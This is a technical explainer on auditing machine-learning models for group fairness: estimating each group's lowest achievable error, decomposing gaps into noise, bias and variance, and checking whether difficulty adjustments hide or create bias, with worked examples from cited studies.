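$$\hat e^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min(q_i,\, 1-q_i)$$

If everyone calls one scan positive, 70% call a second positive and half call a third positive, the estimated lowest possible error is (0 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3, or 27%. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposed this method. It uses only the labels, so a hospital could apply it without releasing any scans.

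The estimate of the lowest possible error is too low when each case has few labels, and it is always zero when each case has only one. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the estimate is never too high on average if the labels follow the true probabilities. It also shows that, as labels accumulate, the shortfall shrinks quickly for clear cases but slowly for close ones.

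This can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose three people label each case, every case in one group has a 90% chance of being positive, and every case in another has a 60% chance. The lowest possible error rates are 10% and 40%, but the estimates will average 9% and 24%. A perfect model would then appear to have an excess error of 1 percentage point in the first group and 16 in the second. Collecting more labels per case largely solves this problem. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 labels per image, Ushio and colleagues calculate that the shortfall is below 0.3 percentage points.

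The labels used to estimate the floor must also come from the same task the model is tested on. On those same images, the estimated floor is higher than an actual model's error rate, which is impossible for a true floor. Ushio and colleagues explain that the repeated labels came from people who saw only shrunken images, while the original labels reflect the full-sized ones. Similarly, if labellers disagree more about group B only because they know it less well, the estimate of B's floor will be too high and the estimate of its excess error too low.

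A model's calibrated scores can't safely replace repeated labels. For example, a model that gives everyone in the well-documented group a score of 40% is calibrated, but putting its scores into the formula gives a floor of 40%, when the true floor is 20%. Isotonic calibration adjusts scores to match outcomes while preserving their order. Ushio and colleagues prove that it gives the right floor with enough data if the original scores rank cases correctly.

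Learning curves offer another estimate. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, train a model on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to each group's error rate:

$$\text{error}(n) = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the level the error would approach with unlimited data. Suppose the error is 20% with 1,000 examples and 16% with 4,000. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the error is heading for 12%, but if $\beta$ is 0.25, it is heading for about 6%. More points on the curve help to distinguish the two, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $\delta$ is often hard to estimate from realistic amounts of data. It also includes any error that the chosen kind of model would make however much data it had.

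An auditor can also estimate a group's lowest error by training models on that group alone and taking the best result. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) estimate the lowest loss this way, using nested cross-validation. They set aside part of a group's data, use the rest to train and compare several kinds of model, retrain the best one, and measure its loss on the part they set aside. Choosing and measuring on the same patients would make the estimate too low.

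Konti and colleagues then subtract a margin for sampling error from the estimated floor, because an estimate that is too high could hide a group's excess loss. In small groups, the margin can be almost as large as the estimate. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, it lowered the estimated floor from 0.237 to 0.027, which raised the hospital's apparent excess loss by 0.21.

### Why a trained model gives only an upper bound

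No predictor can beat the floor, so a trained model's error rate is at or above it, apart from chance variation in the test set. That error rate is therefore an upper bound on the floor, and using it in place of the floor gives a lower bound on the excess error. Suppose the 17% in the opening example is really the error rate of the best model anyone has trained for group B. If someone later trains a model that errs on 9% of the same cases with the same inputs, group B's excess error was at least 9 points, and B may have had more avoidable errors than A.

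Training on one group alone can loosen the bound. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that separate models for each group had higher error rates for both groups than a shared model, because each separate model had fewer examples to learn from.

To show that one group has more avoidable error than another, an auditor also needs a lower bound on the other group's lowest possible error. Some statistical methods provide one without training the best possible model. Chen and colleagues tried three such methods on Adult, a widely used census dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

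| Method | Floor for men | Floor for women |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | At most 29% | At most 13% |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.1% to 4.0% | 0.1% to 2.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 10% to 19% | 4% to 7% |

The nearest-neighbour method suggests that men's incomes are harder to predict, and the other two are consistent with that. But the ranges from the second and third methods don't overlap for either sex, so at least one of those two must be wrong. These estimates are too inconsistent to support a claim about a difference of one or two points in excess error.

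### Noise, bias and variance

Excess error doesn't explain why a model falls short. Chen and colleagues divide a group's error into three parts by imagining that developers train the same kind of model on many random samples of data. The gap in error between two groups is then the sum of the gaps in the three parts.

| Part | What a larger value for one group means | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The inputs predict the outcome less well for that group | Measure additional variables |
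| Bias | This kind of model fits the group worse, even when many training samples vote on each prediction | Use a more flexible kind of model |
| Variance | Predictions for the group depend more on which examples happened to be in the training data | Collect more training examples, especially from that group |

Noise equals the floor for squared error, but not for error rates. Suppose a person has a 60% risk, so the floor is 40%, and eight out of ten trained models flag this person. The expected error is 44%, so the excess is 4 points. In the decomposition, however, noise contributes 24 points and variance 20, because the two models that depart from the best prediction are sometimes right by chance. An auditor can use the parts as a guide to remedies, but shouldn't use them to measure the excess error.

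If noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap in error only by using more information or by adding bias or variance. In practice, adding bias or variance usually means making predictions worse for the group with less noise. Chen and colleagues consider this only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more.

In experiments on the Adult dataset, two gaps between men and women needed different remedies. The model missed 39% of high-earning men and 45% of high-earning women. The gap in false negative rates fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and the fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 points. More data of the same kind wouldn't reduce the gap in false positive rates, which was about 8 points.

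Among people in management jobs, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain men's pay better than women's in those jobs, in which case finer job categories could help.

In a second experiment, the model used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict deaths in intensive care. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), but the model's error rates for them differed greatly, so base rates alone don't explain the gap. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which gives developers a specific place to look for missing variables. In a third experiment, on book reviews, the squared error in predicted ratings was 0.36 for female authors and 0.22 for male authors. The learning curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less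 represented sex could eliminate that gap.

Variance is the easiest part to measure, because a developer only has to retrain the model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on resampled versions of the same data. In the COMPAS data, the models split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of the test cases, so the prediction for those defendants depended on which model a developer kept. Predictions in COMPAS were about equally unstable for both races, but in the Adult data they were less stable for men than for women.

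Cooper and colleagues conclude that most standard fairness benchmarks are close to fair once researchers account for this arbitrariness. An auditor who tests a single trained model can't tell a lasting gap from one that would change with retraining.

### Two other ways of dividing the gap

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish aleatoric discrimination, which comes from the data distribution, from epistemic discrimination, which comes from developers' choices and their incomplete knowledge of the best model. To separate the two, they ask what is the highest accuracy any classifier could reach while keeping the difference in error rates between groups below a chosen limit. They attribute a model's shortfall from that accuracy to epistemic discrimination.

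Trained models show only that a given accuracy is possible. Wang and colleagues add an algorithm that calculates a ceiling no classifier can exceed, so the true limit lies between the accuracy that trained models reach and this ceiling. On Adult and COMPAS, the best existing methods for making models fairer came close to the ceiling, and Wang and colleagues conclude that new methods of this kind have little left to gain on such data. The ceiling depends on a model's estimates of each person's group and outcome, so poor estimates would misplace it. The researchers also trained and tested on the same records to remove sampling error, so the result doesn't show how well these methods work on new people.

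Under this terminology, a gap between the lowest errors two groups could have is a form of discrimination. In a comparison of excess errors, the same gap is a reason not to blame the model. The calculation can be the same in both cases, even though the terms suggest opposite conclusions.

*FairTree* also divides gaps into bias and variance, but defines those terms differently. To test whether a trained model's errors differ by age, for example, it sorts the test cases by age and keeps a running total of how far each error is from the average error. If the total moves further from zero than would be likely by chance, the method splits the cases at that age and searches again within each part. Repeating the test on squared errors shows whether the spread of the errors changes with age.

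In this method, bias means that predictions for a subgroup are systematically too high or too low, and variance means that they are more scattered. An essay-scoring system could give non-native speakers lower marks than they deserve, which is bias, or grade their essays erratically, which is variance. In simulations with 500 cases, the method correctly identified 89% of the datasets with only bias and 83% of those with only variance.

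The method was less reliable for small groups and correlated traits. It detected a bias 91% of the time when the affected group made up 20% of the cases, but only 32% of the time when the group made up 10%. When essay topic was the true cause and boys and girls tended to choose different topics, it named the right cause in only two thirds of the simulations.

FairTree doesn't estimate the lowest error each group could have, so the variance it measures includes noise. The paper interprets high variance as a sign that the model has learned a group's features less well than the majority's. High variance may also mean that the group's outcomes are less predictable from the available inputs, in which case retraining wouldn't help.

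### Training groups separately and together

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, examine whether a shared model makes a gap between groups larger than it needs to be. They begin with further evidence that difficulty depends on the model. They measured how well ResNet-18, a standard image network, distinguished each pair of the 20 broad classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The network separated flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly but was much worse at separating insects from other invertebrates.

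The rankings of the pairs were always positively correlated across models, from simple classifiers to large pretrained networks, but sometimes only weakly. The distance between the average images of two classes explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty. An auditor therefore can't reliably find the hard group by inspecting the data without training a model.

Bell and Sagun next compare two gaps. The estimated gap $\tilde d$ is the difference in accuracy when they train and test a separate model for each group. The observed gap $d$ is the difference when one model learns from both groups. The amplification factor is

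$$k = \frac{d}{\tilde d}$$

If separate models are right 90% of the time for group A and 80% for group B, and a shared model is right 89% and 77% of the time, the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 12, so $k$ is 12/10 = 1.2.

A test on CIFAR-100 used two artificial groups of equal size, an easy one of flowers and aquatic mammals and a hard one of two kinds of land mammal. The shared model learned the training images of both groups perfectly, but on new images the accuracy gap between the groups was wider than with separate models. Across 30 such tasks, $k$ was 1.19 for ResNet-18, with a margin of 0.12, and 0.84 for LeNet, an older and simpler network. LeNet's lower figure is only weak evidence in its favor, because the simpler models had poor accuracy overall and may have done badly on both groups.

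Training choices also affected amplification. For ResNet-18, it peaked early and then fell to slightly above 1, so stopping training early could make the gap worse. Widening the network brought $k$ close to 1. Penalising predictions that change sharply with small changes in the image brought it below 1, while weight decay, a common way of discouraging complex models, made almost no difference.

Bell and Sagun then tested real groups. They trained ResNet-18 on FairFace, a collection of photographs of faces, to place people in one of nine age ranges. Every racial group had the same number of images and the same mix of ages. The shared model, trained on all groups, did worst on faces that annotators had labelled Black. The gap between these faces and those of each other group, with one exception, was larger in the shared model than between separate models for each group. For faces labelled white,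 the gaps with other groups were always smaller in the shared model.

Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from around the world, and the groups were quarters of the income range, again of equal size. In the shared model, the gaps between the poorest quarter and each of the others were larger, while the gaps between the richest quarter and the two middle ones were slightly smaller. There were too few images to give each income group the same mix of objects, so the FairFace comparison is better controlled.

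On FairFace, adding images of Black people until they outnumbered those of each of the other groups by about 1.6 to 1 reduced the gaps. Showing the model the existing images of Black people twice as often also helped, but less.

A factor above 1 is good evidence of an avoidable gap, because separate models achieved a smaller gap with the same inputs. A factor of 1 is weaker evidence that a gap is unavoidable. If a shared model is five points less accurate than the separate models in both groups, the gap is unchanged and $k$ is 1, but both groups have at least five points of excess error. The separate models' error may also be far above the lowest possible error, and further above it for one group than the other.

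Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, found that training on equal numbers from each group can be the wrong choice when the task is harder for one group. They trained networks on different proportions of men and women, and counted the group with lower accuracy under a 50–50 split as the harder one. Men were the harder group for recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities. A training set with 80% men narrowed the gap between men and women by 3.4 points compared with an equal split, and slightly raised overall accuracy. Women were slightly harder for detecting lung opacity in chest X-rays, and 60% women worked better than 50%.

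A group can have this kind of difficulty without having a high error floor. In one simulation, the researchers reversed 40% of the women's labels, and accuracy for women reached about 78%. No model could exceed 60% if the test labels were also reversed that often, so the women's cases were harder to learn from without being harder to predict. Extra examples can help in that situation, but they can't lower a floor. Claucich and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the model and can mislead if one group's examples are less varied than the other's.

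### Minimising the worst error or the worst excess error

If the groups' lowest possible error rates differ, requiring equal error rates can harm one group without helping the other. In the opening example, group B's error rate can't fall below 17%, so equal rates would require at least 50 more errors per 1,000 people in group A. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) makes this objection to equal error rates in general. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) proposes minimising the error rate of the worst-off group instead. It shows that every group does at least as well under this rule as it would under the best model with equal rates.

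But minimising the worst error can direct effort to a group whose errors are mostly unavoidable. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which a developer must predict the same number for everyone, either 0.3 or 0.6. In group 1 the outcome is always 0.1. In group 2 it is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Each group's excess error is measured relative to the better of the two options for that group.

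| | Predict 0.3 | Predict 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, group 1 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Squared error, group 2 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Excess, group 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Excess, group 2 | 0.03 | 0 |

Minimising the worst error selects 0.6, where the worst error is 0.26 rather than 0.29. Compared with 0.3, this lowers group 2's error by only 0.03 and raises group 1's by 0.21. Minimising the worst excess selects 0.3. Decision theorists call this kind of excess "regret". *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) develops the same approach for data with known groups. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) applies it to estimates of treatment effects from several sites, because minimising the worst error can lead a model to overfit a few noisy sites.

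Minimising the worst excess can go wrong too. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, slightly simplified here, there are three models to choose from:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, group 1 | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| Error rate, group 2 | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Worst error | 100% | 90% | 51% |
| Worst excess | 60 points | 50 points | 51 points |

The lowest available error rates are 0% for group 1 and 40% for group 2. Minimising the worst excess selects model 2, while minimising the worst error selects model 3. Model 3 is clearly better, because its error is only one point higher for group 1 and is 50 points lower for group 2. The first rule selects the worse model because it measures group 1's error against that of model 1, which is useless for group 2. If the developer could use model 1 for group 1 and model 3 for group 2, both groups would have their lowest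 available error and the conflict would disappear.

Minimising the worst excess error also neglects any group whose inputs are poor. The sparsely documented group has an excess error of zero, so this rule would give it no priority despite its 40% error rate.

Konti and colleagues trained models on medical data to minimise the worst group's excess loss, with mixed results. The models did best when the groups' floors differed and each group was large enough to estimate its floor. In a test on an American health survey, the researchers gave each group of participants different features so that the floors would be further apart. Their method's worst excess loss was 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373 for the alternatives. When the groups kept their original features, the floors were close together, and minimising the worst group's ordinary loss using only the features all groups shared did slightly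 better.

In a similar test on four hospitals with different features, the method did worse than the alternatives (0.219 against 0.178 to 0.201). Konti and colleagues think the unreliable floors of the smallest hospitals, including the Swiss one, are a likely reason. Their model also differed from most of the alternatives in design, so the choice of what to minimise accounts for only part of these differences.

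### The floor depends on the inputs

A group's floor depends on both the group and the information a model has about it. Konti and colleagues prove that if two groups come from the same population, and one has all the medical tests that the other has plus some additional ones, its lowest achievable loss is no higher than the other's. This holds because a model can always ignore the extra tests.

Better inputs can therefore make unavoidable errors avoidable. In the sparsely documented group, no model can do better than flagging nobody with the existing records. Suppose a clinic begins to record as much about these people as about the well-documented group, and can then tell their risks apart equally well. The lowest possible error falls from 40% to 20%. If the model still flags nobody, it makes the same errors as before, but its excess error rises from zero to 20 points.

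The health survey shows the same dependence in real data. When Konti and colleagues changed which features each group had, the gap between the highest and lowest estimated error floors grew from 0.04 to 0.07, although the participants and their illnesses were the same. In the Adult dataset, Wang and colleagues deleted each feature value 10% of the time for men and 10%, 50% or 70% of the time for women. Deleting more of the women's data lowered the highest accuracy possible with similar error rates for both sexes.

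An auditor who publishes a floor, meaning the lowest error a group could have, should list the inputs it assumes. A bank that scores applicants by postcode alone may do as well as the best predictor that uses only postcodes, but make many more errors than the best one that also uses income and repayment history. The auditor can estimate both floors and report how many errors the missing inputs cause in each group, without deciding whether the bank should have collected them.

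## How an adjustment can hide bias, and how to check it

An adjustment for difficulty attributes part of the gap between groups to the difficulty of their cases and the rest to the model. If the measure of difficulty already contains the bias the auditor is looking for, the adjustment also removes that bias from the measured gap, and the result looks the same as it would for a fair model.

### Difficulty scores from the audited model

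The simplest way to go wrong is to measure difficulty by the audited model's own errors. Suppose two groups of 1,000 examples are equally hard, but the model errs on 10% of group A's and 30% of group B's. An auditor who calls an example hard whenever the model gets it wrong will find this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy" examples | 900 | 700 |
| Error rate on them | 0% | 0% |
| "Hard" examples | 100 | 300 |
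| Error rate on them | 100% | 100% |

With a reference mix of 20% hard examples, both groups have a standardised error rate of 20%. This would happen with any model and any two groups, because the "hard" examples are exactly the ones the model gets wrong.

The model's loss has nearly the same flaw. With two classes, a loss above 0.69 means the model gave the correct label a probability below 50%, so its answer was wrong. The model's confidence is less circular because it doesn't depend on the label. But comparing groups at equal confidence only tests whether the model is equally accurate in both groups at a given confidence. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a poorly fitted model can pass that test.

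Using a pool of models to measure difficulty reduces the problem. If the audited model is one of five in the pool, each of its errors still adds a fifth to the share of models that fail on that example, so the auditor should leave it out. That isn't enough if the other models learned from similar data, because the auditor can't tell from their answers whether an example is really hard or the models share a weakness. For example, Bell and Sagun's shared network widened the gap between Black faces and most others, and an auditor who used it to score difficulty would attribute that extra gap to the faces themselves.

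### Conditions that result from unequal treatment

Recorded conditions such as lighting can carry bias even though they don't come from a model. Suppose a photographer sets the lights for pale skin, so that 10% of photographs of light-skinned people and 50% of photographs of dark-skinned people are underexposed. A face-recognition system makes errors on 2% of well-exposed photographs and 10% of underexposed ones in both groups. The raw error rates are 2.8% for light-skinned people and 6% for dark-skinned people, but the gap disappears when we compare photographs with the same exposure.

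The algorithm treats equally good photographs alike, but the whole system, which includes the camera, makes more than twice as many errors on dark-skinned people as on others. If the photographer exposed dark-skinned people's faces as well as everyone else's, errors on them would fall from 60 per 1,000 people to 28. An auditor who reported only the adjusted rates would hide a fault that is easy to fix.

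In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) measured skin brightness in 127,319 police photographs taken in nominally controlled light. Brightness averaged 139 for Black men and 188 for white men on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Faces that are too dark or too bright contain less detail, so the software more often confuses two different people. For Black men, one matching algorithm's false match rate rose from 0.037% when both photographs had medium brightness to 0.046% when both were very dark. For white men, it rose from 0.010% to 0.026% when both were very bright. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the lighting for each person.

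Brightness explains little of the gap between groups in these data. With both photographs at medium brightness, the same algorithm still had a false match rate of 0.33% for Black women and 0.036% for white women. A commercial algorithm had the opposite gap, with rates of 0.026% for Black women and 0.053% for white women. The brightness categories are also an imperfect measure of exposure. Wu and colleagues defined them by ranking all the photographs together, so a correctly exposed photograph of someone with very dark skin could count as too dark. An auditor who controlled for these categories would partly be controlling for skin colour.

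Bad lighting can also put white people at a disadvantage. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection to study the similarity scores the software gave to pairs of photographs of the same woman. White women had lower scores than Black women, and many of the white women's photographs were overexposed. The researchers matched pairs across the two groups by the difference in brightness between the two photographs, and kept the 1,000 pairs per group with the smallest differences. This shrank the gap between the groups' scores by 47%. Keeping only pairs with more varied brightness across the face shrank it by up to 58%.

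Scores improved for both groups, which suggests that better photographs would help everyone. But the percentages don't show how much of the original gap was due to lighting, because the researchers got them by keeping small selections of good photographs. With 10,000 pairs per group instead of 1,000, the first method reduced the distance by only 24%.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels can create a gap that survives an adjustment for difficulty. If a model with two possible answers errs on a share $e$ of a group's examples, and a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong at random, the measured error rate is

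$$e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\eta = e + \eta(1-2e)$$

Suppose a model errs on 5% of easy examples and 30% of hard ones in both groups, but 10% of group B's labels are wrong. The measured error rates for B are then 14% and 34%. With a reference mix of 60% easy examples, the standardised error rates are 15% for A and 22% for B, although the model's true error rates are the same for both groups. The false gap is nine points on easy examples and four on hard ones, so a gap that is widest on the easiest examples is a reason to recheck the labels.

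Labels can also hide a real gap if they are wrong in the same way as the model. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each group have a disease, and doctors record 90 of those cases in group A but only 60 in group B. A model trained on these records flags exactly the recorded cases. Its measured false negative rate is zero in both groups, but the true rates are 10% and 40%. The 40 missed patients in group B count as healthy people whom the model correctly cleared, and a model-based difficulty score would probably rate them as easy. Reweighting can't reveal these missed cases, so the auditor would have to test a sample of people recorded as healthy.

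In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested how sensitive audits are to label errors by randomly flipping up to 30% of the test labels while keeping each model fixed. In every dataset, the percentage change in calibration error was larger for the smallest group than for the largest. In one test of income prediction, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%.

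Random label errors that are equally common in every group don't by themselves shift a small group's error rate more than a large group's on average, so part of this effect is probably noise from having fewer cases. Real label errors may be worse, because they can be more common in one group and mostly go in one direction.

### Controlling for too little or too much

Statisticians call the first of these mistakes omitted-variable bias. It occurs when an analysis leaves out a relevant factor that differs between groups. For example, if lenders consider applicants' payment history but the data don't include it, a difference in payment history can look like discrimination. The reverse mistake, included-variable bias, occurs when an analysis controls for something that doesn't justify the difference in treatment.

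*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates included-variable bias with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. Suppose 60% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma, and the company promotes everyone who does. An analysis that compares employees with the same schooling finds no racial gap in promotions, because it controls for the diploma requirement that causes the gap.

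Controlling for every available variable therefore isn't the safe choice it may seem. Jung and colleagues propose a method called risk-adjusted regression, which uses each variable only as far as it predicts something relevant. Their application is the New York police's decisions to frisk people for weapons, and the method has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk $\mu$, here the probability that a frisk would find a weapon, from all the available information, including race.
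2. Compare decisions across groups while controlling for that risk alone. With $a$ as the decision and $c$ as the group, the regression is

$$\log\frac{P(a=1)}{P(a=0)} = \theta_c + g(\mu)$$

where $g$ describes how frisks depend on risk and $\theta_c$ is the gap at equal risk.

3. Imagine that officers also saw something missing from the records, such as a nervous answer, and calculate how much it could change the result.

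The data cover 2.2 million stops between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

| Comparison with white people | Odds of a frisk, Black and Hispanic people |
|---|---|
| No controls | About 1.7 times as high |
| All recorded variables as controls | About 1.2 times as high |
| Estimated risk as the only control | About twice as high |

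The gap at equal risk is larger than the raw gap because the white people officers stopped were more likely to have a weapon (an estimated 2.7%, versus 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people). The analysis with every control gives a small gap because it includes variables such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but hardly predict a weapon. The gap at equal risk remained when Jung and colleagues assumed that a missing factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

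The method assumes that finding a weapon is the only good reason for a frisk. Jung and colleagues checked one alternative, that police might reasonably act differently in different places. When they also controlled for location, the ratio for Hispanic people fell from 1.9 to 1.6, and the ratio for Black people stayed at about 2.0.

An auditor of error rates can replace the frisk with a model error and the risk with a difficulty score, and control for that score instead of every feature of the case. The method becomes circular if the auditor trains the score to predict the audited model's errors. Using race to estimate the risk of carrying a weapon is reasonable when the search records are sound, but a difficulty score that uses race can count any weakness the models have with one group as difficulty.

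### Too few comparable cases

Groups overlap when every stratum the auditor compares contains examples from each of them. In Wu and colleagues' data, the groups barely overlapped among pairs of very dark photographs of two different women, with 1.3 million pairs of Black women and 90 of white women. The false match rate was 0.5% for the Black women and zero for the white women. But even at a rate of 0.5%, 90 pairs would produce fewer than one false match on average, so the zero is little evidence that the white women's rate is actually lower.

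Reweighting makes such gaps in the data harder to see because it always gives a number. The effective sample size measures how much information remains:

$$n_\text{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. If all the weights are equal, it is just the number of examples.

Suppose a group of 1,000 has 100 hard cases, and the auditor reweights it so that hard cases count for half. Each hard case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each easy one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778 = 360. The reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted cases.

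Even that can be optimistic, because answers usually vary more among hard cases. If the model errs on 5% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones, the reweighted error rate is 17.5%. A sample of 360 would have a margin of error of 3.9 points, but the correct margin is 4.5.

If the group had only one hard case, that case would get half of the total weight, and the effective size would be 4. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which describes a way to evaluate language-model systems, therefore recommends also checking the largest weight's share of the total.

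A high effective size doesn't show that the weights are right. If the group has no hard cases, all the easy ones get the same weight and the effective size is 1,000, even though the adjustment has done nothing. The effective size can also stay high because the weights correct too little. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) reports simulations in which the overlap between two populations shrank. The effective size fell from 828 to 134 under one set of weights. It fell only from 899 to 644 under weights from a badly specified model, but the bias was four to seven times larger.

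### Very small groups

An auditor can sometimes estimate a small group's error rate by using information from other people. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, start by rewriting the false negative rate of a group $a$:

$$\text{FNR}_a = \text{FNR} \times \frac{\text{group } a\text{'s share of missed positives}}{\text{group } a\text{'s share of all positives}}$$

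If the model misses 20% of all positives, and a group makes up 4% of the positives but 6% of the missed ones, the group's false negative rate is 30%. Calculating the rate this way helps only because the two shares can be estimated with statistical models that use every patient's records. One of these models predicts which group a patient belongs to, so it can also learn from patients who have no outcome or risk score on file.

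In simulations with 200 patients, the researchers' earlier method sometimes gave no estimate, even for the largest group. Their new method gave an estimate for every group at every sample size they tried, from 100 to 2,000 patients, and its results varied much less. They applied the new method to a model used to help decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. It let them separate patients who were neither white nor Black, whom their earlier analysis had put into one category.

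The method assumes that patients with the same records have the same risk whatever their group. If a disease looks different in one small group, the method fills in that group's outcomes partly from patients who don't resemble its members. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their results still held in simulations that violated this assumption, but an auditor who suspects such a difference should collect more cases from the group.

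### Differences and ratios

The way an auditor compares two rates can change which gap looks worse.

| Error rates | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 1 point | 2 |
| 20% and 30% | 10 points | 1.5 |

In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) asked five sets of authors why they had trained their models with differences rather than ratios. All five had followed earlier work. Yeh and colleagues prefer ratios unless there is a reason to use differences in a particular application. They measure the relative gap as one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, which equals the difference divided by the larger rate. A limit on the relative gap therefore also limits the difference, but a small difference can occur with any ratio.

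This argument overlooks that differences show how many more people are harmed. Raising an error rate from 20% to 30% harms 100 more people in every 1,000, while raising it from 1% to 2% harms 10 more. Ratios of small rates are also unstable. If two groups of 200 have two and four errors, the ratio of their error rates is 2, which could easily be due to chance.

Changing the reference mix can also move the gap and the ratio in opposite directions. In the hidden-gap example, going from a mix of 80% easy examples to one of 40% raises the standardised gap from 10 points to 16 but lowers the ratio from 2.0 to 1.8. An auditor could choose the mix to make the disparity look smaller on either measure, so it is best to report both groups' rates so readers can compare them.

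### Checks before trusting an adjusted gap

After matching or reweighting, the auditor first checks balance by comparing the groups on every recorded trait that could affect difficulty, including those the adjustment didn't use. If 15% of group A's scans and 40% of group B's come from an old machine, the groups are still not comparable, even if their difficulty scores match.

Next, the auditor repeats the adjustment with difficulty measures from different sources. Suppose a raw gap of 10 points shrinks to 1 point with scores from a pool of similar models, but only to 7 points with scores from patient human judges and 6 points with recorded image quality. Group B's examples are much harder for the models than for people, so the models in the pool probably share a weakness. If the gap shrank to about 1 point with all three measures, difficulty would be a much better explanation, unless the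 judges had the same weakness.

The third check is to look at the results for each stratum, because an average can hide gaps in opposite directions. In the New York data, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people among those at low risk, but less often among those at high risk. Jung and colleagues point out that if most Hispanic people were low-risk and most Black people high-risk, most members of both groups could have grounds to complain.

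The fourth check is whether the confidence interval includes uncertainty in the difficulty score. Most software treats the score as exact. Jung and colleagues instead drew 100 new samples from their data, with replacement, and repeated the entire procedure, including risk estimation, on each one. An auditor who uses a pool of models can do the same by retraining the pool and re-sorting the examples into strata for each sample.

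This widens the interval but doesn't remove the bias that a noisy score causes. In the equal-treatment example, the whole ten-point raw gap comes from the mix. Suppose the score puts a random 10% of examples in the wrong stratum. With a reference mix of 60% easy examples, the standardised rates are then 12.3% and 16.5%, so the adjustment removes only about six of the ten points. Averaging scores over more training runs reduces this bias.

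### Planting bias on purpose

The last check is to add a known bias and see whether the audit detects it. In the same example, with error-free strata, an auditor could change a random 10% of the model's right answers on group B to wrong ones. B's standardised error rate should rise from 15% to 23.5%. If the auditor had defined difficulty by the model's own errors, the new errors would all become "hard" examples and the adjusted gap would stay at zero, which would reveal that the definition is circular. To imitate a weakness shared by a whole pool of models, the auditor must add errors to every model's answers.

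Jung and colleagues tested risk-adjusted regression in a similar way. They built an artificial population of ten million stops in which officers ignored race but relied on signs that were poor evidence of a weapon. At equal risk, the odds of being frisked were 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people. On a sample of 100,000 stops, risk-adjusted regression produced nearly the same figures, while a regression with every control showed almost no gap.

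Roy, Girmachew and Chavan applied the idea to a complete audit procedure in *KAISEN* (2026) to see when each part stops working. They generated three random cohorts of artificial patients for each of 16 diseases. In some cohorts they made the model rely on misleading data columns that stood in for social disadvantage. In others they reversed about 40% of uninsured patients' labels.

One part of the audit diagnoses the cause of a gap by changing the suspect columns to see how much the predictions move. It also compares how far predictions and labels disagree in each group. Each row below covers 48 cohorts.

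| Planted problem | Audit blamed the model | Audit blamed the labels | Audit found no material gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Model | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Both | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| Model, but the audit tested the wrong columns | 0 | 12 | 36 |

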